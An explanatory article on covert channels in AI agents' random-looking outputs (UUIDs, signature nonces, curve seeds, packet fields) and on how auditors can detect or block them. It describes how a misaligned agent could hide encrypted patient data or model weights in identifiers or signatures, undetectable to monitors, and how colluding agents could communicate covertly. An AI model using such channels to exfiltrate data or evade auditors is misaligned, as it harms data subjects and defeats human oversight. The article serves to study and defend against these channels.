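# Covert channels in the random-looking outputs of AI agents

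## What a random-looking output can hide

A covert channel passes information through something not meant to carry it. AI agents, which are language models that software equips with tools so that they can act with little or no supervision, create many opportunities for such channels because much of their output is supposed to look random. They make up names for temporary files, send requests containing a nonce (a value meant for one use and often chosen at random), pick seeds (the starting values from which pseudorandom generators compute all their later outputs), and compress their results into files. These hard-to-predict outputs are called high-entropy artifacts. A hidden message can look just as random, so an auditor who reads only the value may be unable to tell the difference.

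An agent that works through a hospital's patient records might write one line to a log every minute and begin each line with a new UUID (universally unique identifier), a 128-bit number that programs use to label things without consulting a central registry. Under the internet standard for UUIDs, the RFC Editor's *RFC 9562*, six bits of a version 4 UUID give the version and variant of the format, and the other 122 are random. The agent could instead fill those 122 bits with an encrypted fragment of a patient's record. The log would work just as well, and anyone who could read it and had the key could recover the fragment.

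Steganography is hiding a message inside an output that looks ordinary, and steganalysis is testing outputs for signs of such a message, usually without decoding it.

### Entropy and capacity

Entropy is the average unpredictability of a value, measured in bits. For an output X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A version 4 UUID from a good generator has 2¹²² equally likely values, so it has 122 bits of entropy, the most that 122 binary digits can have. A log line that always reads "done" has no entropy, so it can't contain a hidden message.

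Capacity is the most information a channel can carry, in bits per output or per second. Information theorists define it through mutual information, the amount by which seeing the received value Y reduces the uncertainty about the sent value X:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the entropy left in X once the receiver knows Y. The capacity is the maximum mutual information over all probability distributions for X. If the agent sets all 122 bits and the log records them without error, no uncertainty remains and the capacity is 122 bits per identifier. If the receiver sees only a dashboard that shows the first eight hexadecimal digits of each identifier, the capacity is 32 bits.

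If the platform that runs the agent randomly generates the identifier and the agent cannot influence it, the mutual information is zero, because the identifier is independent of anything the agent might want to send. The identifier still has 122 bits of entropy and looks the same as before. An auditor therefore cannot determine the channel's capacity from the value alone, because the capacity depends on who chose the value and how free the choice was.

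### The confinement problem

The underlying security problem is much older than language models. A customer runs a program that someone else wrote, the service, and must give it confidential data but wants to stop it from passing that data to the service's owner. Lampson (1973) named the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* and pointed out that it is worse than ordinary malfunction because a leak generally leaves no sign, while a service that does its job badly produces wrong outputs that the customer can use as evidence.

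Lampson listed the ways he could think of for a service to leak data. The service might write to a file that its owner can open, or send the owner a message. It might slow the whole computer down in a pattern that another program can observe. This last channel is noisy, but a suitable code can get information through it as long as the service has some effect on the system, however small. The bill is the example closest to the random identifier. The owner has to receive a copy, so the service can encode data in the amount. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills cuts the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". Eliminating it takes stronger measures.

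Lampson called the bill a "legitimate" channel and used "covert" only for things not intended to transfer information at all, such as the load on the system. In 1999 Millen observed in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that specialists had come to use "covert channel" for leaks through storage and timing, and "information hiding" for contraband carried in permitted communication. A random identifier in a log does not fit neatly into either category, because the log is a permitted communication but the identifier's digits are supposed to mean nothing. The broad definition of a covert channel, information passing through something not meant to carry it, covers all of these cases.

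As a remedy, Lampson proposed masking, in which the caller, not the confined program, determines everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. Customers would write their own bills, as in industrial purchasing, where the customer computes the price from the vendor's published terms and the vendor can refuse the order. For the hospital log, masking means that the platform generates the identifier. For channels such as system load, the operating system also has to make the program's behavior match what the caller specified, perhaps by slowing it down or adding meaningless disk traffic, which can be inefficient. Lampson's less demanding alternative, for a customer who will accept some leakage, was to bound the channels' capacity. Masking protects only channels that someone has identified, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system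 of even moderate complexity.

### When the sender chooses what to leak

Limiting a covert channel's capacity makes sense if leaking fewer bits does less harm. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that this assumption fails when the confined program is a strategic agent, one that can reason about what its counterpart will understand and do.

A conventional program with a leak has no reason to favor the most damaging part of the data, but a strategic agent may. Suppose some fact about the record is both short and harmful, such as whether a patient has a particular diagnosis, and the sender and receiver share enough knowledge of the world that this fact stands out to both as the one to report. Game theorists call such an obvious meeting point a Schelling point. The two parties then agree on the question without communicating, so the channel has to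 carry only the answer, which can be as short as a single bit. The old bounds on leakage still hold, but they are no longer very informative about the worst case.

Schroeder de Witt considers the objection that this is only compression with a shared codebook, and grants that the mechanism is the same, since classical confinement always allowed the sender to use any code. Schroeder de Witt claims the novelty is that the agents select what to keep according to the damage it will do. Researchers in quantitative information flow, a field that measures leaks, already weigh a leak by its worth to an adversary. The note's reply is that in their models the analyst fixes that worth in advance, whereas strategic agents can pick the target themselves. This difference is real but fairly narrow, because a security engineer who already asks which single fact would do the most damage is thinking in much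 the same way.

The practical result is a side condition. A capacity argument supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of three things holds:

- the sender is not strategic;
- the parties lack the shared knowledge to settle on a harmful fact;
- the remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact available.

A yes-or-no diagnosis has an entropy of at most 1 bit, and one version 4 UUID can carry 122 bits, so the hospital log fails the capacity test by a wide margin. When the harm is spread over many bits, as with a large file that is useless in fragments, reducing capacity as usual is often enough and the older reasoning holds. The note is a conceptual argument and reports no experiments. Its empirical premise, that separate agents would converge on the same fact, rests on studies of language models in coordination games. Some of that work is preliminary,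 and it suggests that success depends on shared materials and repeated contact.

### Cachin's measure of security

Capacity is one half of the matter. The other is whether anyone would notice. In steganography the sender has lost as soon as an adversary detects that a message exists, even if nobody can read it. Christian Cachin, a cryptographer now at the University of Bern, turned this into a measurable property in the late 1990s. His model, which Scientific American's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media* describes for general readers, compares two probability distributions. One is the cover distribution, P_C, which describes the outputs when nothing is hidden in them. The other, P_S, describes the outputs when they carry messages. The measure of security is the relative entropy between them:

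D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

For example, if honest bits are 0 or 1 with equal probability and a clumsy hiding method produces a 1 with probability 0.6, the relative entropy is about 0.03 bits for each bit sent. This bias is hard to detect in a run of ten bits. A detector that flags eight or more ones flags 5.5 percent of honest runs and only 17 percent of altered ones. But relative entropy adds up over independent outputs, so a sender with a slightly flawed method becomes easier to detect as it sends more. On runs of 1,000 bits, a detector that flags 537 or more ones has a false-positive rate (the share of innocent outputs that it flags) of about 1 percent and misses only about 2 altered runs in 100,000.

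When the relative entropy is zero, more data does not help an auditor detect hidden messages. Any detector can be described by the set A of outputs it flags. (A randomized detector is a random mixture of such sets.) Its false-positive rate is P_C(A), and the share of hidden messages it catches is P_S(A). Zero relative entropy means that the two distributions are the same, so these rates are equal for every A. A detector that catches 90 percent of the messages also flags 90 percent of the innocent outputs, and an auditor could do as well by flagging 90 percent of all outputs at random. The same reasoning applies to a whole log, provided that the distributions match for entire sequences and not only for individual lines.

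An encrypted message in a random field can be statistically indistinguishable from honest output. For example, a sender can encrypt a 122-bit message with a random key of the same length and never reuse the key. For any message and any 122-bit result, exactly one of the 2¹²² possible keys turns that message into that result. The keys are equally likely, so the results are equally likely, whatever the message was. Without the key, an auditor sees a draw from the same uniform distribution that an honest generator produces, and the relative entropy between the two distributions is exactly zero.

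Practical ciphers stretch a short key over a long message, so their output is not perfectly uniform, and an auditor with unlimited computing power could try every key. These ciphers guarantee only that no feasible test can distinguish the encrypted text from random bits by more than a negligible margin. In 2002 Hopper, Langford and von Ahn based a definition of steganographic secrecy on this idea. They proved that protocols meeting the definition exist if one-way functions do, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography assumes they do. Schroeder de Witt points to published schemes that achieve secrecy without a key shared in advance when the channel has enough entropy.

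Tests of randomness look for uneven counts and repeating patterns. They can expose a careless sender, or a language model that makes up its "random" digits unaided, but they can't detect a competently encrypted message.

In Cachin's model, the sender must reproduce the cover distribution perfectly. Cachin considers that infeasible for text written by people, and Jessica Fridrich, who studies hidden data in digital media at Binghamton University, told Scientific American that no one will ever have a true model of media such as photographs. Generative models made the task more feasible because software can compute the distribution they draw their outputs from. Random identifiers are easier still, because the published standard specifies a uniform distribution and the sender doesn't have to model anything.

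This also explains why random fields are an exception to the usual trade-off between hiding a message and sending more data. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) extends Cachin's framework to agents that exchange messages and call tools. It argues that these agents can make their coordinated behavior look more innocent only by sending less. That is reasonable to expect of the wording of messages or the timing of actions, where the innocent pattern is irregular and hard to imitate. But in a field that should be uniformly random, a sender can use every bit and still leave no statistical trace.

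A structured format leaves less room to hide data. A version 7 UUID begins with a 48-bit timestamp and leaves 74 bits for random data. Encrypted text in the timestamp would produce implausible dates, which an auditor could spot. A version 8 UUID leaves 122 bits to the implementer, and the RFC Editor lists embedding extra information as one of its uses, so an auditor has no standard distribution to compare it with.

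### How much fits

An agent that outputs one version 4 UUID a minute can leak at most 122 bits a minute through them, or about 2 bits per second. At that rate, the time a leak takes depends almost entirely on the size of the secret.

| What leaks | Size in bits | Version 4 UUIDs needed | Version 7 UUIDs needed | Time at one version 4 UUID a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 minute |
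| Encryption key | 256 | 3 | 4 | 3 minutes |
| Image of 225 kilobytes | 1.8 million | 14,755 | 24,325 | 10 days |
| Model of one terabyte | 8 trillion | 66 billion | 108 billion | about 125,000 years |

These are upper limits, reached only if the agent controls every free bit, the receiver sees every identifier and the sender uses no bits for error correction.

The table includes an image for comparison with richer media. Schroeder de Witt estimated for Scientific American that a method for machine-generated audio could hide about 225 kilobytes in 30 seconds of voicemail, or some 60,000 bits per second. A single log of random identifiers is a very slow channel by comparison, but it is still fast enough to carry a key, which may unlock everything else.

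*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses a model the size of the one in the last row as its example of a theft worth preventing. The figure of 125,000 years assumes a single slow log, but the total leak depends on the number of outputs as well as the bound on each one. If 10,000 agents each wrote one identifier a second, their combined ceiling would be 1.2 million bits per second, and the whole model could leak in about 76 days.

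*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US Defense Department's 1985 computer security criteria (the Orange Book), classed a channel above 100 bits per second as "high" because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it did not seem right to call a system secure if it could leak as fast as a common device could print. Channels below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings. Where possible, a system was to let its administrators audit any channel that might exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds. The hospital log's rate of 2 bits per second is a fiftieth of the "high" level, twice the acceptable level and 20 times the auditing threshold.

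Millen thought little of these limits. The terminals in question were teletypes, already rare by 1999, and some hardware channels carried thousands of bits per second and were nearly unavoidable. Even at the lower limit of 1 bit per second, a 512-bit encryption key would leak in eight and a half minutes. Schroeder de Witt's point about short, damaging facts generalizes this criticism. A limit in bits per second determines how long a secret of a given size will last, and the secrets that matter most can be tiny.

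The 1985 figures were a compromise, because slowing a covert channel often slowed the computer for its legitimate users too. Current US guidance sets no figure. Under the relevant control in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalog, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, organizations look for covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. The control is not in any default baseline, including the one for high-impact systems. Under an optional enhancement, described in Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis*, the organization reduces the bandwidth to values it chooses. Random identifiers hardly require the old compromise, since a platform can generate a UUID as easily as an agent can.

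### Three threats

What an auditor can do depends heavily on who is hiding the data. One possibility is that an intruder controls the server running the model and hides stolen data, perhaps the model's own weights, in ordinary responses. Because the model itself isn't doing the hiding, the defender can compare the responses with the model's expected behavior. In the scheme Rinberg and colleagues propose, a trusted machine repeats the computation from the recorded inputs (a replay), and departures from the expected behavior put a bound on how much an intruder could be leaking. They state that the scheme gives no protection if the model was meant to reveal the weights.

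The other two threats come from the agent. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) distinguishes models that encounter adversarial data from uncompromised models that endanger confidentiality, for example because they pursue misaligned objectives. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among the replies that agents bring novel security threats. These are the opinions of people who chose to respond, and they do not measure how often the threats occur.

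In indirect prompt injection, an attacker misleads an agent by planting instructions in a web page, e-mail or document that the agent reads. Neither the server nor the model has been tampered with, so replaying the same inputs would only reproduce the hidden message. But the planted instructions are part of the input, so an auditor with a complete record of the inputs might find them.

When an agent acts on its own aims, there is no intruder or planted text. The receiver might be another agent, or a later run of the same model that reads the old log. A replay again shows nothing wrong. In one standard test, the auditor poses as the other party to see whether the agent responds, but Schroeder de Witt argues that this stops working once agents can authenticate their messages to one another.

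Masking blocks this channel whether the agent was misled or is acting on its own initiative, because in either case the agent does not choose the identifier. If the server is compromised, masking works only when the identifier comes from a machine the intruder does not control.

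## Signature nonces and the seeds of US elliptic curves

A platform can take over choosing identifiers because they don't have to be secret. Digital signatures are harder to protect this way because many signature schemes need a new random number for every message, and anyone who learns that number can work out the signer's private key. The signer therefore usually picks the number alone, and everyone else has to trust the choice.

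### The number behind a signature

A digital signature lets anyone check that the holder of a private key approved a message. An agent might sign a payment, a software release or a request to another service. ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm, is one of the most common schemes. Trail of Bits' *ECDSA* (2020) describes it as the older Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA) applied to an elliptic curve, a set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b modulo a prime p. A rule defines how to add two points, and adding a point to itself repeatedly multiplies it by a whole number. The multiplication is fast, but nobody knows a practical way for today's computers to recover the number from the result.

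The signer has a private key d and publishes the point Q = dG, where G is a fixed base point. The order n of the base point is the number of distinct multiples it has, about 2²⁵⁶ on the widely used curve P-256. To sign a message m with hash H(m), the signer picks a nonce k between 1 and n − 1 and computes

r = x-coordinate of kG (mod n)

s = k⁻¹(H(m) + dr) (mod n)

The pair (r, s) is the signature. A verifier calculates the point

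(H(m)s⁻¹)G + (rs⁻¹)Q

and accepts the signature if the point's x-coordinate equals r. The nonce doesn't appear in this test, and practically every value of k gives a signature that passes. A valid signature is strong evidence that the signer had the private key, but it reveals nothing about how the signer picked k. The verifier can't even see k, because getting it from r would mean undoing the multiplication.

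The nonce has to be secret because the second equation has two unknowns, d and k, and anyone who knows k can solve for d. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-110HTZ5M · jsrsasign* records a recent high-severity failure of this kind. Under Node.js, the JavaScript library jsrsasign seeded its generator with the language's ordinary random function and the clock, so every ECDSA nonce was determined by the state of a generator not meant for secrets. The signatures were valid, so ordinary verification could not have exposed the flaw.

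### Subliminal channels and kleptography

Gustavus Simmons, then a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, realized that this kind of freedom could carry a message. In *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (1984), two prisoners are planning an escape, and the warden will carry their letters only if he can read them. The prisoners insist on authenticating the letters because the warden might forge some, and he agrees because he can check that the authentication data match the open text. Simmons showed that these data could contain a second message that the warden's check would not reveal, and called this a subliminal channel.

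Simmons later traced the idea to work on arms-control treaties in the late 1970s. Sensors were to report whether a missile silo was occupied without revealing which one. Ten hidden bits would be enough to identify one silo among 1,000.

An ECDSA signature on P-256 has 512 bits. About half are needed to prevent forgery and the nonce accounts for the rest, so one signature can hide almost exactly 256 bits. That is more than twice the capacity of a version 4 UUID and enough for an encryption key. In 1993 Simmons showed that a signer using DSA, whose signatures then had 320 bits, could use essentially all of the corresponding 160 bits. The receiver needs the signer's private key to read at this rate, and could then also forge signatures. A receiver without the key gets only a few bits per signature, because the sender's work roughly doubles with each added bit. An agent leaking data to an accomplice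 may be willing to share the key, so an auditor should assume a capacity of 256 bits per signature.

The signer in Simmons's story takes part in the plot, but Adam Young and Moti Yung considered a signer who is the victim. *The Dark Side of "Black-Box" Cryptography* (1996) is about sealed devices such as Capstone, an encryption chip that the US government was promoting at the time. The owner can see the device's inputs and outputs, but not how it works. Young and Yung showed that a manufacturer could make such a device leak the owner's private key through its normal output. They called the study of this kind of theft kleptography, and described attacks on several systems, including RSA and DSA.

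In their design, the device encrypts the leak with the manufacturer's public key. An engineer who takes the device apart can discover that it leaks but can't read what it has leaked, because only the manufacturer has the matching private key. An owner who doesn't open the device can't tell it from one that doesn't leak. The channel needs very little capacity, since a P-256 private key is only 256 bits long, and with that key the manufacturer can sign anything in the owner's name.

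With AI agents, too, the threat depends on who controls the signing code. An agent that holds the key and writes its own signing code can hide data in all 256 bits of the nonce. If the agent instead sends its messages to a separate signing service, it doesn't choose the nonce and so can't hide anything there, but whoever wrote the service can.

### Defenses and their limits

The simplest remedy is to have the signer compute the nonce instead of drawing it at random. RFC 6979, a specification that Thomas Pornin published in 2013, derives the nonce from the private key and the hash of the message, so the same key and message always give the same signature. Outsiders still can't predict the nonce, and a poor random generator can no longer expose the key. Ed25519, a newer signature scheme, includes a similar rule.

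A signer that follows the derivation rule can't choose its nonce. But outsiders can't check that it follows the rule, because repeating the derivation requires the private key and signatures made with other nonces also pass verification. Electisec observed this when the same message and key produced two different valid signatures. An auditor who holds the key can recompute every nonce and detect any deviation, but could also forge signatures. Testing the device with a spare key avoids that risk, though the device might follow the rule during the test and deviate afterward.

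Strict determinism can also expose the key if an attacker disturbs a device while it signs the same message twice and compares the two results. "Hedged" signing protects against this by mixing fresh randomness into the derivation of the nonce. For an auditor worried about hidden messages, this is worse than strict determinism because it gives the signer a free choice again.

Some schemes, such as RSA with fixed padding and the BLS scheme that Boneh, Lynn and Shacham published in 2001, allow only one valid signature for each message and public key. Ordinary verification therefore catches a signer who varies the signature. In *Subversion-Resilient Signature Schemes* (2015), Giuseppe Ateniese, Bernardo Magri and Daniele Venturi proved that such schemes stay unforgeable even when someone has tampered with the signing software, as long as the software always produces valid signatures. They also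 showed that a broad class of randomized schemes is insecure against tampering even if each signature uses a single random bit. At one bit per signature, a 256-bit key leaks in 256 signatures.

A unique signature closes only the channel inside the signature. The signer may still be able to choose when to sign, what to write in the message, or whether to return an error, which the proof assumes never happens. Information can also be hidden in the public key when it is generated, as in Young and Yung's attack on RSA. Unique signatures may also become harder to use, because a large quantum computer would break both RSA and BLS. ML-DSA, the main signature scheme that NIST has standardized as a replacement, adds fresh randomness to each signature by default.

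A second party can also help choose the nonce. In a typical design, the signer commits to its own contribution, the second party then supplies another, and the nonce combines the two. The second party can check from r that the signer used both contributions, without learning the nonce. The nonce is random if either contribution is, so the signer can't steer it. Some bitcoin hardware wallets use this method, with the owner's computer as the second party.

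The guarantee fails if the wallet and the computer's software collude, which could happen when one company supplies both. A signer can also break off the procedure depending on the result. Each decision to finish or break off can convey up to one bit, so someone has to count the failures. The finished signature looks like any other, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the procedure took place.

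Ilya Mironov and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz proposed a more general defense in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* (2015). A reverse firewall guards against a corrupt computer by re-randomizing its outgoing messages in transit, so that they do the same job but no longer contain the sender's choices. The firewall holds none of the user's secrets, and an honest computer loses no security if the firewall is corrupt.

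This works only if an outsider can re-randomize the messages, and ECDSA barely allows it. If (r, s) is valid, so is (r, n − s), so a firewall can always pass on the version with the smaller second number. This is a form of canonicalization, which means rewriting an output into one standard form so that the choice among equivalent forms carries no information. It removes only one of the 256 bits, and changing r to a fresh random value requires the private key. Ateniese and colleagues designed a reverse firewall for signatures that anyone can re-randomize, but a platform would have to adopt such a scheme and route everything its agents sign through the firewall.

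Of these defenses, only unique signatures let an outside verifier confirm that the signer could not choose among several valid signatures for the same message. A platform that runs agents would probably find it easier to keep both the key and the signing code away from the agent. This is Lampson's masking again, and it shifts the trust to whoever supplies the signing service.

### The unexplained seeds

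ECDSA also depends on a random-looking number that the signer usually doesn't choose, because most users take their curve from a standard. In 2000 NIST published a set of curves that included P-192, P-224, P-256, P-384 and P-521, each named after the length in bits of its prime p. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) explains that these five have the form y² = x³ − 3x + b. The choice of b drew suspicion because, although nearly every value should be safe, a designer might know of exceptions. Some are publicly known, and *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography* gives the example of curves whose number of points equals the size of the underlying field, on which undoing the multiplication is very easy. Anyone can test for the known weaknesses, so people feared one that only the designer knew about.

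The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied a 160-bit seed for each curve, and a standard procedure derived the coefficient b by hashing the seed with SHA-1. Nobody can run the hash backward, so a designer could not choose b first and then find a seed for it. But a designer could try one seed after another and publish the first that gave a suitable curve. SafeCurves, a website run by the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, demonstrates this with curves such as BADA55-VR-256. That curve is "verifiably random" in much the same sense as the NIST curves, yet its coefficient begins with the hexadecimal digits BADA55, which would happen by chance about once in 17 million tries.

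Taking the seed from a famous constant doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the designer still chooses the constant and the steps that turn it into a curve. The Brainpool curves of 2005 have seeds taken from π and e. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) calculated that a designer working under plausible versions of Brainpool's rules could produce a curve with a weakness that only one curve in a million has.

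Distrust of the NSA predates the curves. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) recounts that in the early 1990s, supporters of the rival RSA system claimed the NSA was promoting DSA because the agency had put a back door in it. The NSA did put one in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardized, and Cook notes that concern about the curves grew after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. In 2014 Bernstein asked Jerry Solinas of the NSA where the seeds had come from. Solinas replied that he had hashed a humorous English message but no longer remembered the wording. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes one version of his recollection, "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

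Koblitz and Menezes thought a deliberately weak curve implausible. *Abandoning ECC* (Garret, 2015) quotes Matthew Green's summary of their calculation, that for the NSA to have succeeded, about 2²⁰⁹ of the 2²⁵⁷ possible curves for P-256 would have to be weak, or one in 2⁴⁸ (about 280 trillion). Even at that rate, the weak curves would form a far larger class than any known weakness covers, and the NSA would have had to be the only one to notice it.

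Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, shared this view but wanted to end the speculation. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, published in October 2023, he offered $12,288 for the inputs that had produced the five seeds, and three times as much if the winner gave it to charity. Solinas had died earlier that year. Valsorda treated the problem as password cracking, in which people would hash likely sentences about Jerry and a raise until one matched a seed. He warned that the second-hand recollections might be wrong.

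*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an internal research version of the company's model Claude where the seeds came from, without mentioning the passphrase theory. The model found the answer in less than half an hour. According to *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026), it guessed that the program that produced the seeds had used a random number generator from a 1990s C library, and looked for traces of one. In some of the agency's seeds, the first bit of every 32-bit word was zero, which would happen by chance once in 5,810 cases. This pattern matched the generator lrand48. For the five curves in the bounty, the program had kept fewer bits of each output, so the model used lattice reduction to recover the generator's internal state, then ran the generator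 backward to its starting value.

The starting values were clock readings, in seconds since 1970. According to *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026), the program started the generator from the current time, drew 20 bytes as a candidate seed, tested the resulting curve and drew again if it failed. Valsorda wrote his own version of the program and reproduced the published seeds.

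| Curve | Generator started (UTC) | Position of the published seed | Usable seeds skipped before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-192 | May 18, 1997, 14:45:34 | 139th | 0 |
| P-521 | August 8, 1997, 01:12:04 | 1,136th | 0 |
| P-256 | August 16, 1997, 01:52:34 | 1,842nd | 1 |
| P-384 | August 30, 1997, 14:50:08 | 2,688th | 0 |
| P-224 | April 3, 1998, 12:52:07 | 7,026th | 3 |

The method also reproduces five seeds from an earlier banking-industry standard, ANSI X9.62. *A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026) confirms that Anthropic's team gave the prize, which had tripled to $36,864, to the Internet Security Research Group, the nonprofit behind the free certificate service Let's Encrypt.

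### What reproducing a value proves

For 25 years anyone could have run statistical tests on the seeds, but passing them would not have shown how the seeds were made. The hash of a joke, the output of a generator seeded from a clock, and a value chosen by a malicious search can all look like 160 random bits. The pattern of zero bits was a useful clue, but a person who looks for enough patterns will eventually find one with odds of 1 in 5,810.

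Reproducing the seeds is a provenance check, which establishes how a value was produced instead of judging it by its appearance. The evidence is much stronger because the generator has only 48 bits of state, so it can produce at most 2⁴⁸ of the 2¹⁶⁰ possible 20-byte values. The chance that an unrelated random seed would be among them is at most 2⁻¹¹², or about 1 in 5 × 10³³. The method reproduces ten seeds, all with starting times between May 1997 and April 1998, when Solinas was supposed to have made them.

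The match shows which program produced the seeds, but not that it was run only once. Somebody looking for a weak curve could have tried many starting times and published the best result, and the published seed would be just as reproducible. The finding does limit how much choice there was. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2²⁶, and Valsorda generously allows a choice among the first 16 usable candidates from each starting time, which adds four bits. The total is about 30 bits of freedom, compared with 160 for an arbitrary seed.

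With 30 bits, a designer could have aimed for a weakness that affects about one curve in a billion. In 2017, Bernstein and Lange described a technique for reaching a much smaller hypothetical class of weak curves. It needed 70 bits of freedom, so Valsorda considers it completely ruled out. A secret weakness common enough to find with 30 bits remains logically possible. For P-256, it would have to affect about 2²²⁷ curves, 260,000 times as many as in the calculation that Green summarized, and researchers would have had to miss it for more than 25 years. Cook goes a little too far in saying that Anthropic's researchers showed there was no backdoor. In *Claude за полчаса раскрыл тайну чисел от АНБ*, Antipov (2026) more carefully calls a planted weakness much less plausible but not mathematically excluded.

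Some details are still unexplained. The program skipped about half of the seeds that seem usable, including the 876th candidate in the run that led to P-256. Valsorda suggests that a bug may have rejected good curves, or that the test drew on the same generator and used up some of its output, but neither explanation fits well. The 16-candidate allowance in his estimate is meant to cover these gaps. Antipov adds that nobody has worked out how the published seed of another NIST curve, B-163, was produced, or where the base points of P-224, P-256, P-384 and P-521 came from. The base points matter less, because on these four curves undoing the multiplication is equally hard from any base point.

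The same reasoning applies to an agent's log. Suppose an agent creates an identifier with a known generator seeded from the clock, and an auditor reproduces it exactly. If the agent could have seeded the generator at any second within an hour, it had 3,600 identifiers to choose from, so the audit only reduces the channel from 122 bits to almost 12. To close the channel, the auditor would also have to fix the seeding time. Replaying a language model's output has the same weakness if the model's operator can choose the seed.

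To reproduce a value, an auditor must also be able to obtain or guess its inputs. This is harmless for a public constant, and a clock reading is among the most innocent origins a seed can have. But anyone who can reproduce a signature nonce can also calculate the private key, as the jsrsasign flaw shows. Deterministic nonces prevent this by including the private key among the inputs, but this also keeps outside auditors from checking them.

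## Identifiers in network packets

An auditor who can't reproduce a value exactly may still know what kind of program should have produced it. Many programs leave regular patterns in values that look random, so the auditor can detect a hidden message that lacks those patterns. The classic examples of such values are two numbers in the headers of Internet packets.

### Two fields that look random

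The Internet Protocol (IP) carries data in packets, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) turns the packets into a reliable stream. TCP numbers every byte so that the receiver can put the data in order and notice gaps. When a connection opens, each side picks a 32-bit initial sequence number to count from. If every connection started at zero, the receiver could mistake a delayed packet from an old connection for part of a new one, and an outsider could easily guess the numbers needed to insert forged data.

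The IP identification field (IP ID) is a 16-bit number in each packet of IPv4, the older and still common version of the Internet Protocol. If a packet is too large for the next link, a router breaks it into fragments, which all carry the packet's IP ID so the receiver can match them up. The sender may choose any number that isn't already used by an earlier packet whose fragments are still in transit.

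Both fields seemed like good hiding places because almost all Internet traffic contained them, routers rarely changed them, and receivers accepted nearly any value. Murdoch and Lewis wrote in *Embedding Covert Channels into TCP/IP* (2005) that people commonly believed hiding data there was easy. Covert TCP, which Craig Rowland published in 1997, put the message directly in place of the number. Joanna Rutkowska's Nushu (2004) encrypted the message first so that it looked random.

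An AI agent doesn't normally choose either number, because the operating system fills in the headers. To use this channel, the agent would need control over the machine's network software.

### What the tests caught

Murdoch and Lewis acted as a passive warden, an observer who can read the traffic leaving a network but can't change it. They studied how the open-source operating systems Linux and OpenBSD generate the two fields, and devised 14 tests. Eleven check whether the numbers fit a genuine operating system, and three look for signs of hidden data, such as the quirks of particular tools for hiding it.

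In OpenBSD's 32-bit initial sequence numbers, the first bit flipped only when the generator changed its key, after two hours or 30,000 connections. The next 15 bits never repeated a value under the same key. The bit after those was always zero, and only the last 15 came straight from a pseudorandom generator.

The zero bit alone exposes a sender who fills the whole field with encrypted data. Encrypted data have a one in that position half the time, so the sender's chance of escaping detection halves with each connection and is below one in a million after 20. In Cachin's measure, this position contributes 1 bit of relative entropy per connection, compared with 0.03 for the biased coin in the earlier example. Checking it produces no false positives, because genuine OpenBSD connections always have a zero there.

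The test for repeated values is slower. Murdoch and Lewis expected a repeat after about 181 random 15-bit values, but the chance of one by then is only about 39 percent. It reaches 50 percent after a little over 210 values.

From version 2.4, Linux gave consecutive IP IDs to packets that routers might fragment, counting separately for each destination. After two such packets, a random IP ID had a 1 in 65,536 chance of fitting the sequence. In version 2.2, Linux generated the initial sequence number by computing a hash, replacing its top byte with a counter that went up every five minutes, and adding the time in microseconds. An auditor whose clock was within about eight seconds of the machine's could subtract the time and check the counter. A random value had a 1 in 256 chance of passing this check.

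Covert TCP matched none of the operating-system tests. Nushu encrypted its message, which concealed the content, but the sequence numbers it produced lacked the structure of Linux's. Nushu also reused part of its encryption when the same combination of addresses and ports recurred, which happened about once in 1,000 connections in Murdoch and Lewis's experiments. Comparing two such connections cancels the encryption and exposes the tool. A third program, devcc, hid data in the lowest bit of TCP timestamps, but on slow connections that bit was too random, which revealed the channel.

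These error rates come mostly from the generators' source code and probability theory, with little testing on live traffic. Murdoch and Lewis argued that genuine traffic would always pass the tests based directly on the code, which are all but the timestamp test. That holds only if the auditor has the right version of the code. Partway through the Linux 2.4 series, the developers changed the five-minute counter to start at zero on startup instead of at a value based on the date, so a test written for the early versions would flag innocent traffic from the later ones.

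The auditor loses this advantage if the sender reproduces the generator's structure, which Murdoch and Lewis showed was possible for the sequence numbers of both systems. But reproducing the structure leaves fewer bits for a message. An OpenBSD sequence number has at most 30 free bits, and a counter has none after its first value. Murdoch and Lewis noted in their slides, *Covert channels in TCP/IP*, that respecting the structure of the IP ID greatly reduces the channel's bandwidth.

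### The generator as the baseline

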